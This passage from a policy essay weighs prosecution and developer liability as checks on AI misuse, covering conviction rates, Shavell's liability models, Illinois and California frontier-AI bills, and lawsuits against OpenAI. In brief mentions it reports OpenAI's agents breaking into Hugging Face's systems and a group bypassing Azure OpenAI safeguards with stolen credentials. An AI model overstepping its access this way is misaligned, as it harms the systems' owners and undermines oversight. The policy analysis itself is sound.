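There is no newer figure for these crimes yet. The Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2025 to 2026* (2026) leaves them out because the police are moving to a new reporting system. The United States has less data. Federal courts sentenced 525 people for crimes that used hacking in fiscal years 2014 to 2021, between 55 and 81 a year, with no clear trend. GAO, the congressional auditor, found that the country lacks comprehensive data on cybercrime, so any American rate is partly guesswork.

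### What AI does to the odds

AI lets people commit crimes they previously lacked the skill for, and lets each of them commit more. If the number of investigators doesn't rise as fast as the number of crimes, the chance of getting caught falls for everyone. Staffing was already growing more slowly than crime in England and Wales. Knowles (2026), in *Cyber crime surges faster than police staffing in England*, reports that fraud and computer misuse rose by 88% in five years, while the staff who investigate them grew by 31%. The average caseload rose from about 311 to 448 offenses per employee.

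Automation also lowers the punishment an offender can expect per victim. A court could give the operator of the print-management attack a longer sentence for 395 victims than for one, but not 395 times longer. When the victims are spread over 48 countries, the police in each may see only a few of them and not realize that the cases are connected.

Attackers already choose their targets and servers partly to make prosecution difficult, according to a security executive quoted in TechTarget's *The prosecution gap*. The United States has no extradition treaty with Russia or China, and requests to foreign governments for evidence can take so long that the data is gone. AI makes cross-border crime easier, for example because scammers no longer need to write good English.

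Some people who commit these crimes aren't free to stop. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) describes scam centers in Southeast Asia that use trafficked people as forced labor. The threat of an American prison sentence is unlikely to deter these workers. It might deter the people who run the centers, but only if their own government is willing to arrest them.

AI can also help investigators. A company that runs a model on its own servers may have a record of every request, along with the customer's payment details and internet address. With a warrant, the police can use that record to show a suspect's intent, which is often hard to prove. This works only if the company keeps such records and knows who its customers are. Regulation that requires both would therefore complement prosecution by making it more effective.

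An open-weight model running on the offender's own computer sends nothing to the developer. In May 2024, federal prosecutors charged a Wisconsin man with using Stable Diffusion, an image model that anyone can download, to make obscene images of children. Investigators said they found him because Instagram reported his account after he sent images to a teenager. Someone who never shared the images might have escaped notice. In hacking cases, investigators can still look for traces on the victim's network, on rented servers and in cryptocurrency payments, but many victims don't keep the logs that a prosecutor would need.

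### Who has gone to court

Since 2024, police and prosecutors in several countries have pursued people who misused AI. In three of these cases, the suspects all lived where the police investigating them could make arrests. In October 2024, Hong Kong police arrested 27 people over a romance scam that used deepfakes and took about $46 million. The same month, a Tokyo court gave a suspended sentence to a man with little technical training who had used free chatbots to write ransomware. In February 2025, Japanese police arrested three teenagers accused of using ChatGPT to improve a program for breaking into a mobile phone company's systems.

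Prosecution can fail even when the person responsible is known. A political consultant admitted arranging calls that imitated President Biden's voice before New Hampshire's 2024 primary. Federal regulators fined him $6 million, but a jury acquitted him of all criminal charges in June 2025.

In December 2024 Microsoft brought a civil suit against a group it calls Storm-2139, whose members had used stolen customer credentials to get into its Azure OpenAI service, bypassed the safeguards and sold access to others. Buyers used the service to make sexual images of celebrities, among other things. Because the credentials were stolen, Microsoft's account records initially pointed to the theft victims. A court let Microsoft seize a website the group depended on, and in February 2025 the company named four alleged members, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. A civil suit can shut down a service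 without an arrest, but a judgment against someone in Iran is difficult to collect.

The main new federal law, the Take It Down Act of May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Offenders face up to two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a minor. The first conviction came in April 2026, when an Ohio man pleaded guilty. Since May 2026, websites that host users' posts have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, and the Federal Trade Commission can seek penalties from those that don't. The removal requirement probably matters more to most victims, because it applies even if nobody finds out who made the picture.

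These cases are a tiny share of known misuse. The FBI counted 22,364 complaints involving AI in 2025, with losses of $893 million. That is about $40,000 per complaint, nearly twice the average for all complaints. American agencies don't appear to publish a count of convictions for crimes committed with AI. If there had been 100 in 2025, that would be one for every 224 complaints. The share of complaints that led to a conviction would be higher if some convictions covered many complaints.

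But the number of complaints probably understates AI-assisted fraud by a wide margin. The FBI thinks the count may be too low, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, and many victims can't tell whether a scammer used AI. TechTarget cites a security company's finding that about 86% of phishing emails contain AI-generated elements. The company sells anti-phishing training, so it has a reason to emphasize the threat, but even a much lower figure would imply far more AI-assisted fraud than victims report.

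### Where the threat can work

In the example, an expected punishment of $6,000 doesn't deter a crime that pays $50,000, but it would deter one that pays $5,000. The threat of prosecution is therefore most likely to deter people with a job and a reputation who would gain little from the crime. Someone who makes a fake nude image of a colleague often fits this description. The victim may also be able to guess who did it, which greatly improves the odds of an arrest.

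South Korean police recorded about 1,200 deepfake sex crimes in 2024, up from fewer than 200 the year before. They caught nearly 700 suspects, a far higher rate than any other cited here, and roughly 80% of the suspects were teenagers. Some of the increase in recorded crimes reflects victims' greater willingness to come forward after a public scandal, but it also suggests that catching offenders doesn't quickly deter others when the tools are free and most offenders are teenagers.

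Prosecution can also reach domestic fraudsters, people who resell access to models, and professionals who misuse their position. In April 2026, two American cybersecurity workers each received a four-year prison sentence for attacking companies with ransomware. According to TechTarget, every significant recent cybercrime conviction involved defendants in countries that cooperated with the United States. The alleged leaders of the ransomware group LockBit and the Russian group Evil Corp have been under indictment for years but are apparently safe in Russia.

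### Locking people up and spending more

Supporters of enforcement can reply that a hacker in prison can't attack anyone, even if the sentence doesn't deter others. This effect, called incapacitation, could be large because about 2 to 5% of offenders commit half or more of all crimes, according to the National Institute of Justice. AI may concentrate crime further, since one person with a few hundred agents can do the work of a gang.

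That person is hard to catch in time. With a 0.3% chance of conviction per crime, an offender would commit 333 crimes on average before being convicted. AI could make it possible to commit that many in a few weeks, while an international investigation still takes months or years. Others may also take the offender's place. After police from ten countries seized LockBit's servers in February 2024, ransom payments to the group fell by 79%, but the number of ransomware groups claiming victims rose from 98 in 2024 to 138 in 2025.

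The second reply is that low arrest rates partly reflect low budgets, which could grow. a16z has asked Congress to increase them. In England and Wales, a 2.5% charge rate for recorded computer misuse would have required about 1,400 charges instead of 61. That increase is small compared with the more than 280,000 charges police brought for other crimes with victims that year. Charge rates can also change. Fraud charges, for example, rose by 49% in a single year.

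Money helps less when there is no suspect. The police closed 68% of their computer misuse cases that year without identifying a suspect, and they had already set aside most reports for lack of a promising lead. The scale in the United States is also much larger. Convictions for 2.5% of the complaints the FBI received in 2025 would mean about 25,000 convictions a year. Federal courts sentenced 66,662 people for all crimes in fiscal 2025, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sourcebook of Federal Sentencing Statistics*. State courts could take some of the cases, and a good investigation can resolve hundreds of complaints at once, but reaching that rate would still require a major expansion.

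Some of the money might do more good if the police spent it on reducing what criminals gain. In 2025 an FBI team tried to stop transfers of stolen money in 3,900 cases and froze $679 million, or 58% of the total. If a hacker expected to lose 58% of the $50,000, the gain would fall to $21,000, and a 1.05% chance of conviction would be enough to deter the crime. But the team reached only a small fraction of victims, and the money it froze equaled about 3% of the losses people reported that year.

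Better treaties would help too. A United Nations convention on cybercrime had 74 signatories by mid-2026, but only three countries had ratified it, and it needs 40 ratifications to take effect. More than 80 countries belong to an older agreement, the Budapest Convention, but Russia and China do not.

### Attackers who don't fear a trial

Becker's calculation assumes the offender would suffer from the punishment. In January 2025, a soldier who had asked ChatGPT about explosives blew up a truck outside a Las Vegas hotel. He shot himself just before the explosion. Police recovered his questions, which helped explain what had happened, but had nobody to prosecute.

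Prosecutors mostly cannot reach state-backed attackers either. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude in attacks on about 30 organizations. The company could close the accounts, but the people behind them are unlikely ever to appear in an American court. North Korea's Lazarus Group stole $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency in February 2025, and its members work for the government that would have to hand them over. Sanctions and diplomatic pressure may influence such governments, and a March 2026 executive order directs American agencies to apply that kind of pressure to countries that shelter cybercriminals.

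The threat of prosecution gives little protection against a catastrophe, even if it deters most would-be offenders. Suppose it deters 90% of them. If 10,000 people are considering a fraud worth $40,000 each, the threat prevents $360 million in losses and leaves $40 million, which a rich country can bear. If ten people are considering releasing an engineered virus, one of them, likely the one who cares least about prison, will still go ahead, and a single release could cause a catastrophe.

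Punishment also can't keep increasing with the harm. Someone who kills a million people faces the same life sentence as someone who kills ten, and the National Institute of Justice reports that there is no proof the death penalty deters. The legal economist Steven Shavell pointed out that lawsuits have a similar limit, because defendants can't pay more than they own.

Criminal law can still help before a catastrophe, because planning a mass killing is already a crime, but the police can only make an arrest if somebody notices the plan. The company running a hosted model may be the first to see warning signs from a plotter who uses it, if it looks for them. If the plotter uses an open-weight model at home, the police have to rely on a mistake elsewhere, such as a suspicious order for DNA or a message to the wrong person.

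## Whether developers are liable for harm done with their models

The police may never identify a hacker, but the company whose model the hacker used is usually easy to find. If developers had to pay for harm from misuse they should have foreseen, they would have a reason to train and release models more safely, even without a rule requiring it. If the law shields developers, it can punish only the person who misused the model.

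American law leaves it fairly open whether developers are liable for harm done with their models. Someone who carelessly makes a crime easier can be liable for negligence if the crime was foreseeable, but courts often put all the blame on the criminal. Victims can also sue over a defective product, though judges have disagreed about whether software counts as a product. In 2005 Congress shielded gunmakers from most lawsuits over crimes that other people commit with their guns, but it has passed no such law for AI developers.

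### Lawsuits compared with rules

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) compares the two on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay for the harm, whether anyone is likely to sue, and what each system costs to run.

Liability works well if companies understand their risks better than officials do, because it lets each company choose its own precautions. Developers know a lot that officials don't, such as how a model behaved during training and what customers ask it to do. But governments know more about some dangers, especially weapons, and AISI's tests show that outsiders with access to a model can learn a good deal about it.

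Liability's cost advantage over regulation may also be smaller than it first seems. Courts act only after someone is hurt, while a regulator has to inspect careful companies too. But there are only a few frontier developers to inspect, and a trial over who caused a pandemic would be long and expensive.

The difficulty of suing is a bigger problem. Someone who loses money to a fraudulent email usually can't tell which model wrote it. In the Monterrey case, Dragos had the intruder's files, but the intruder had used two companies' models. If that attack had done damage, even with those files a court would have had to decide how much each model contributed and whether the intruder could have carried out the attack without them. If only one victim in ten could sue successfully, courts would have to award damages of ten times the harm to give a developer the right incentive, and the developer might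 be unable to pay.

### A tenth of the loss

Someone with $30,000 has no more reason to fear causing a $100,000 accident than a $30,000 one, because a court can't collect the difference. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, works out what this does to safety. Society is best off if a company chooses the level of care x that minimizes

x + p(x)·L

where x is also the cost of that care, p(x) is the probability of an accident, and L is the loss if one happens. A company with assets y that are smaller than L will instead minimize roughly x + p(x)·y, so it takes too little care.

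An AI company worth $10 billion that risks causing $100 billion of harm weighs only a tenth of the loss. If a safeguard cut the yearly chance of disaster from 0.2% to 0.1%, it would prevent $100 million of expected harm a year (0.001 × $100 billion) but save the company only $10 million in expected damages. If the safeguard cost $15 million a year, the company would do without it.

That calculation assumes strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. If a court would consider the safeguard part of reasonable care, a company without it faces $20 million in expected damages (0.002 × $10 billion), and a company with it faces none. It is then worthwhile for the company to spend $15 million on the safeguard, but still not $50 million, even though the public would gain $100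 million. Shavell likewise finds that a lack of assets weakens the incentive to take care under both rules, but less under negligence.

Legislators could require developers to buy insurance. Few would buy full coverage voluntarily, because nine-tenths of the $10 billion company's premium would cover losses it would never have to pay. Compulsory insurance helps if insurers can see how careful a company is and set its premium accordingly. If they can't, an insured company has even less reason to be careful. An insurer could easily confirm that a developer had hired outside testers, but would find it harder to judge how well its staff supervised a training run.

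The largest developers may be able to pay very large damages. Analysts expected a valuation of up to $1 trillion ahead of OpenAI's planned stock market listing, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*. A company of that size would fear a $100 billion judgment, though its value would fall sharply after a catastrophe, leaving less to pay damages. But a severe pandemic could cost many trillions of dollars, and a person who removes the safeguards from an open-weight model may own almost nothing.

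Shavell's 1983 paper concludes that activities with serious hazards to health or the environment need direct regulation. Its companion, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984), finds that combining liability and regulation is generally better than using either alone, since regulators misjudge risks and some injurers escape lawsuits or can't pay. On this reasoning, lawsuits could handle much of the everyday harm from AI, but they are a poor replacement for rules meant to prevent catastrophes.

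### Blaming the user first

In *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI*, the investment firm a16z proposes that courts presume the user is liable for what a model produces in response to a prompt. A victim could overcome this presumption if the developer was clearly responsible, for example because it designed the product for wrongdoing.

The firm accepts that the law generally aims to put liability on whoever is best placed to prevent the harm, and that only developers and the companies deploying a model can change how it works. But it objects that, if held liable, they would protect themselves by refusing whole categories of legitimate requests. It also expects lawsuits to leave the market to a few large companies and to discourage developers from publishing open-weight models. The firm is probably right about open-weight models, but victims might want developers to be more cautious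 about publishing models they can't withdraw.

LawAI warns that if the law penalizes developers for having their model weights stolen but not for publishing them, some may publish to avoid the risk. It suggests pairing strict liability with a safe harbor, which protects companies that meet certain conditions, or limiting strict liability to the largest developers.

Some of the firm's principles would probably make models safer. It wants to ensure that developers don't face greater liability for looking for possible misuse and building safeguards against it. Otherwise a company's own tests could become a plaintiff's best evidence that it knew of the danger, and its lawyers might advise against running them. Companies that promptly reported failures to an agency such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would also get protection for what they reported.

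Other principles would mainly reduce what developers pay. Suppose a hacker causes $1 billion of damage, and a jury finds the hacker 90% at fault and the developer 10%. Under joint and several liability, victims could collect the full $1 billion from the developer if the hacker had no money. The firm wants each defendant to pay only its own share, so victims could collect only $100 million from the developer. The hacker in such a case has often disappeared, which would leave the victims to bear most of the loss.

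The firm also suggests capping damages, which affects a company's incentives in the same way as a lack of assets. With a $1 billion cap, a company risking $100 billion of harm would weigh only 1% of the loss, even if it could pay for all of it.

The firm's proposed limits on liability for AI follow two precedents, a federal compensation program for vaccine injuries and a 1994 law that bars many lawsuits over older small aircraft. Vaccines and aircraft designs need federal approval before sale, but the firm wants the limits for AI without any such approval.

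### A shield for catastrophes in Illinois

Liability was already in dispute over California's vetoed SB 1047 when a much broader shield came up in Illinois. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), or SB 3444, would have protected developers from liability for "critical harms" unless they caused them intentionally or recklessly. The bill defined these as harms that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did at least $1 billion in property damage. They also had to involve either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model that acted without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime for a person.

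To qualify, a developer would have had to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a summary of its risk assessments. OpenAI backed the bill (Tolomia, 2026, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*). It argued that the approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while still getting the technology to people and businesses (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*).

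The shield would have protected a developer that was merely careless. Oddly, victims of a weapon could have sued such a developer if the weapon injured 99 people, but not if it injured 100. The shield would have covered a large disaster caused by an AI agent acting on its own, when there may be no misuser to punish, but not an attack directed by a person, like the one in Monterrey, however much damage it did.

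Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that a company's state of mind typically doesn't matter when its activities are highly dangerous, so the bill set "the bar very low." Gabriel Weil of Touro University, who has worked with legislators on bills to increase developers' liability, called the approach "pretty indefensible."

There is a reasonable case for shielding developers from some liability. The economists Schwartzstein and Shleifer point out that courts make errors, and that the resulting risk discourages companies from entering a market or trying something new. They argue that governments can sometimes do better by studying a danger in advance, setting safety standards, and protecting companies that comply, in some cases completely. But SB 3444 let a developer write its own safety protocol. A developer could instead have accepted outside scrutiny, by agreeing to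 the European Union's safety requirements or letting a federal agency evaluate its models, but the bill didn't require it to.

Anthropic opposed the bill as a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability." It supported SB 3261, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, which would have barred large developers from using or deploying a frontier model that posed an unreasonable catastrophic risk. Munis reported that SB 3261 would also make developers liable for serious harm to children. But as introduced, the bill gave victims no new right to damages. It set fines of up to $1 million per violation for large frontier developers and $50,000 for large chatbot providers, and the state attorney general would have had to sue for them.

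SB 3444 never got out of committee, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). Both companies then supported SB 315, which became law in July 2026 after passing the House unanimously, as the Daily Herald reported. SB 315, formally the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires annual outside audits from 2028 and reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Only the attorney general can enforce it, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The act gives private citizens no right to sue, according to BillTrack50.

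Those fines are tiny next to the harms the law is meant to prevent. A $3 million fine is 0.003% of a $100 billion loss, so the law relies much more on audits and publicity than on the threat of fines.

Two other Illinois bills would have made lawsuits easier. HB 5044 would have held chatbot providers strictly liable for harm their products cause. EPIC (2026), a privacy advocacy group, testified for it in May. The other bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* (2026), set out rules for suing developers over defective designs and inadequate warnings.

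### Europe drops its liability bill

In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help victims prove their cases. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a victim showed that a company had broken a relevant duty and that the breach had probably influenced what the AI did, the court could have presumed that the breach caused the harm. In February 2025, the same week that Vance spoke against AI regulation in Paris, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

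European victims still have some remedy after the withdrawal. A separate directive on defective products, adopted in 2024, treats software as a product and applies to products put on the market after December 8, 2026. It makes manufacturers strictly liable, and a hacker's part in the harm doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes. This is nearly the reverse of the rule Andreessen Horowitz wants. But only individuals can claim, and not for property they use solely for work, so a water utility couldn't recover the cost of its damaged pumps.

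### What the current cases could reach

American states have meanwhile been using existing laws. On June 1, 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman, accusing them of aggressively marketing ChatGPT while concealing serious risks. Florida's attorney general called it the first state lawsuit against the company, according to Fischer's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) also names the OpenAI Foundation, which runs the resilience program, as a defendant.

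Florida is suing OpenAI to hold it responsible for violence by its users as well as for bad advice. The state wants the court to find that OpenAI broke its law on deceptive and unfair practices, created a public nuisance, and breached its duty of care to consumers, according to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*. The state also argues that ChatGPT is a defective product and cites mass shootings, The Next Web reported. Florida had separately opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI over messages between ChatGPT and the suspect in a shooting at Florida State University, according to CyberMaterial's *State AGs Investigate OpenAI*.

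Less than two weeks after Florida sued, OpenAI confirmed that a coalition of state attorneys general was investigating it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026). In October, eight attorneys general sued the company over harm to minors. Hashim and Irwin report that the states followed the consumer-protection approach New Mexico had used against Meta, which led to a $375 million jury award that March. Kentucky had brought a similar case against Character.AI. Kentucky's complaint could serve as a template for other states, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*.

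The FTC confirmed the same month that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations, CBS News reported. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios. The agency can act against deceptive claims and against unfair practices that are likely to cause consumers substantial injury they can't reasonably avoid, even if no injury has occurred yet. It has used its power over unfair practices against companies whose weak security let hackers steal customers' data, so there is a precedent for holding a company responsible for a crime it failed to prevent.

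| Action | Legal theory | Could it cover catastrophic misuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Florida's suit against OpenAI and Altman | Deceptive practices, public nuisance, breach of duty, defective product | Possibly, if the court accepts that the company is responsible for its users' crimes |
| Eight states' suit against OpenAI | Consumer protection for minors | Hardly, since it concerns harm to the product's own young users |
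| FTC demands to OpenAI and Anthropic | Unfair or deceptive practices | Possibly, if a company misled customers about its safeguards or exposed consumers to likely injury |
| Illinois SB 315 | Violation of a safety statute | Yes, but only through small fines |

Most of these theories protect a company's customers. Someone who gets sick because a stranger used a model to make a pathogen may never have used the model or seen its advertising. Negligence and public nuisance fit that case better because they can cover harm to people who aren't customers. States sued opioid makers for public nuisance with mixed results, and Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson.

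### Who would accept the bill

Someone who wants to regulate the use of AI but not its development could propose that developers pay for all the harm from misuse they should have prevented, and that the government drop most rules on development in exchange. None of the three companies active in this debate has proposed this. Buterin comes closer, since he would try liability for developers and users before any limit on computing power.

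Andreessen Horowitz opposes rules that could stop a release, and its proposed presumption, caps and fault shares would leave developers paying for little of the harm that users cause. But it does not ask for complete immunity, as its guide leaves room for claims over defective designs and for narrow duties where a developer could have anticipated the harm and meaningfully contributed to it.

On liability, OpenAI's position in the spring of 2026 was more extreme than the investors'. SB 3444 would have protected it from paying for its own carelessness in the worst disasters if it published documents much like those it already published. That position fits a wish to avoid regulation better than a sincere belief that punishing harm works. OpenAI moved toward upstream rules later that year, but supporting such rules does not commit it to compensating victims.

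Anthropic turned down a liability shield that would have benefited it, which is good evidence that it accepts at least ordinary liability. It also asked for stricter upstream rules, so it wasn't offering liability as a replacement for them. But the fines in the Illinois bills it supported were negligible for a large developer, and neither bill required developers to insure against harm they might cause.

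## How companies responded to California's SB 1047 and SB 53

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote two bills on frontier models. SB 1047 would have imposed safety duties enforceable by lawsuit, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. SB 53 mostly requires disclosure, and Newsom signed it exactly a year later.

The difference between the bills helps show what companies were objecting to. A company that opposed upstream rules in general should have opposed both. If it minded only the cost or the liability, it should have dropped most of its objections by 2025. If it thought states were the wrong regulators, it should have opposed both bills and supported a federal law with similar duties. The comparison is imperfect because President Trump's return to office and DeepSeek's success came between the two bills and may have changed some companies' positions.

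### What each bill demanded

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have covered models whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol, protect the model from sophisticated hackers, and be able to shut it down promptly. Before release, the developer would have had to test whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The bill would have prohibited release if an unreasonable risk remained.

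SB 1047 covered a model only if it passed both the compute and cost thresholds, which partly addresses the complaint that a fixed number of operations will eventually cover hobbyists. If the price of computing fell until 10²⁶ operations cost $10 million, the bill would no longer have covered a model trained with that many operations.

SB 53 keeps SB 1047's threshold of 10²⁶ operations but does not forbid any release. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), a large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, follow that framework, and publish a report on each new model. The law sets no standard for the framework, so a developer that follows a weak one still complies.

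| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Developers of models over 10²⁶ operations that cost over $100 million to train | Developers of models over 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for those with over $500 million in revenue |
| Before release | Test for critical harms, take reasonable care to prevent them, and hold back a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Publish the company's risk assessments and what it did about them |
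| Shutdown | Ability to stop training and every copy the developer controls | None |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone's life or safety is in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | Protects employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Protects employees who work on safety risks |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30% | $1 million per violation |
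| Liability | Attorney general could sue for damages, including punitive damages | Fines only |

SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to $100 million for a first violation involving a model trained with $1 billion of computing, compared with a maximum of $1 million under SB 53. But a developer would have owed that fine only if the violation had harmed people or property or imminently threatened public safety, whereas SB 53 lets California fine a company for failing to publish a required document.

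The bills also differ on what counts as an incident. SB 1047 counted a model acting on its own without a user's request, if this demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. SB 53 counts a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone, though it also covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026, SB 53 probably did not require a report to the state, though SB 1047 might well have.

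### The letters against SB 1047

OpenAI objected mainly to a state, rather than the federal government, regulating frontier models. In a letter to Wiener on August 21, 2024, OpenAI (2024) supported the goal of developing these models safely but asked for federal policies "rather than a patchwork of state laws". It argued that federal agencies know far more about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and that SB 1047 could drive engineers and companies out of California. It said states could deal with deepfakes, biased hiring software and the construction of data centers.

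The letter did not argue that any particular test or safeguard was too strict. But the federal measures it praised were mostly voluntary commitments, Biden's executive order and a bill to back the government's testing institute, none of which could have stopped a release. If California had deferred to those measures, OpenAI would have had far fewer duties than under SB 1047.

Rob Sherman, a Meta policy executive, wrote that the bill created "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" and placed unrealistic demands on open-source developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Wiener replied that the bill "doesn't ban open sourcing".

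Wiener was right about the text, but the bill did create a problem for Meta. If someone downloaded a Meta model and retrained it on data about weapons, the result would still have counted under the bill as a version of Meta's model. That person would have become the responsible developer only by using at least 3×10²⁵ operations and spending more than $10 million on the retraining. Before publishing a model, Meta would therefore have had to take reasonable care against cheap changes that it could neither see nor undo. One could reply that such changes are the danger of open-weight models and that somebody should have to consider them before release.

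Google warned that California would become "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). A Reuters story carried by ThePrint credits a similar warning to Meta. More than 130 startup founders joined the incubator Y Combinator in a letter criticizing the bill's "vague language". They also argued that developers should not be liable when others misuse their models, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*.

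The investors objected to regulating AI at the developer level. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote to Wiener on August 2 that "regulation at the developer level is effectively non-existent" in the technology industry, and wanted it to stay that way. The firm pointed out that creating a biological weapon and launching large cyberattacks are already crimes, and preferred "penalizing bad conduct" to new rules on the technology. It also thought the bill was unconstitutional because it burdened commerce between states. The NVCA (2024), which represents venture capital firms, likewise wanted legislators to focus on high-risk applications.

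The California Chamber of Commerce led a coalition that opposed "regulating the technology itself". The Chamber's *Floor Alert* (2024) compares a developer to an engine maker who must guarantee that nobody will ever build a dangerous car with the engine, and who is automatically liable if somebody does. The comparison misdescribes SB 1047, which required reasonable care rather than a guarantee and excluded harms to which the model had not materially contributed. The alert quotes the "reasonable care" standard elsewhere.

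Another trade group, NetChoice (2024), called the harms "theoretical" because nobody had yet used a general-purpose model to cause mass casualties. That was true, but a bill that requires testing before release is meant to apply before such harm occurs.

Wiener's best reply was that the largest companies had already promised to do much of this. In *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, published by his office when the bill passed by about three to one, he described it as a measure that "codifies commitments" they had made voluntarily. OpenAI's letter cites the same commitments as a reason not to pass the bill. So the companies were resisting the enforcement that the bill attached to testing, such as audits, lawsuits and a legal limit on what they could release. They can hardly have thought that testing itself was a bad idea or too expensive.

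### What the amendments changed

Unlike its rivals, Anthropic told legislators in July 2024 that it would support SB 1047 if they amended it (Anthropic 2024). It objected mainly to a proposed state office, the Frontier Model Division, which would issue detailed guidance and could enforce it before any harm occurred. Pluribus News reported that Wiener's mid-August amendments dropped the division and the criminal penalties for perjury, and limited civil penalties to cases of harm or a threat to public safety.

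The final text also dealt with several complaints in Andreessen Horowitz's letter of August 2:

| Objection | Bill as passed |
|---|---|
| Executives would have to certify risks under penalty of perjury | An executive signs a statement of compliance, without the perjury penalty |
| A new office could change the thresholds as it liked | An existing agency sets them, and a nine-member board has to approve |
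| Startups that retrain a model could face the full rules, whatever they spend | Full rules apply only above $10 million |
| "Reasonable assurance" of safety is too vague | "Reasonable care", a standard that courts know from negligence cases |
| The shutdown duty covers models the developer no longer controls | Covers only copies the developer controls |
| Competitors could get confidential audit reports through public records requests | Exempts the reports and safety protocols from those requests |
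| Developers would face new liability | Kept, though fines on developers require harm or an imminent threat |
| A state would regulate development | Kept |

Anthropic's position changed the most. On August 21, the day OpenAI announced its opposition, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though it was "not certain of this". It called the compliance burden feasible for companies like itself. It also supported the liability provisions, which it expected to reward developers for safety protocols that actually prevented catastrophes. It still had concerns, including the 72-hour deadline for incident reports, the broad whistleblower protections, the identity checks on cloud customers, and the attorney general's power to seek a court order before any harm occurred.

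The letter wasn't quite an endorsement, and Anthropic had helped to weaken the state's power to act early. But Anthropic accepted a bill that could have cost it a lot of money, which is better evidence of sincerity than support for a bill that would have cost it little. Anthropic also predicted in the letter that stricter, more detailed rules might make sense in "as little as 2-3 years". In June 2026, a little under two years later, it asked for a federal power to block releases, so that request was less of a reversal than it looks.

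Elon Musk, whose company xAI would have had to comply with the bill, endorsed it a few days after Anthropic's letter, calling it a "tough call". His support is hard to interpret because he had warned about AI for years but was also competing with OpenAI and suing it. CalMatters (2024) also lists the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio among the bill's supporters.

The other opponents did not change their positions. Meta repeated its objections after the final vote, CalMatters reported, and Andreessen Horowitz still opposed the bill. Several Democrats in Congress credited Wiener with adding flexibility and clarity through the amendments but still saw "substantial problems" (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) requested a veto, writing that "there was no fixing this bill".

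Wiener had fixed most of the drafting problems that the investors complained about, but they did not change their minds, so drafting was probably not their main concern. Their remaining objections could still have been sincere, because the amendments left the liability and the problem for open-weight models largely in place.

### Newsom's veto

Newsom's veto message gives two main reasons, which support opposite changes to the bill. The first is an argument for covering more models. He feared that a law limited to the largest and most expensive models would create a "false sense of security", because smaller specialized models might be just as dangerous. The second is much closer to an argument for use-based regulation. He criticized the bill for ignoring whether a system operates in a high-risk setting, helps make critical decisions or handles sensitive data, and said it would have applied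 strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system.

But he did not reject upstream rules. He wrote that "Safety protocols must be adopted" and that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He also disagreed with the view that the state had no role in regulating national security risks, which had been OpenAI's main argument. He wrote that a California-only law "may well be warranted" if Congress did nothing, as long as it was based on evidence.

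SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed a year after vetoing SB 1047, has both of the faults he found in the earlier bill. It covers only models trained with enormous computing power and puts most of its duties on companies with large revenues, and it applies regardless of whether a model is used in a high-risk setting such as a hospital. His stated criticisms therefore can't fully explain why he vetoed one bill and signed the other. SB 53's lighter burden is a better explanation. Applying a disclosure rule to the wrong models creates some unnecessary paperwork, but banning their release could do real damage.

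### The working group

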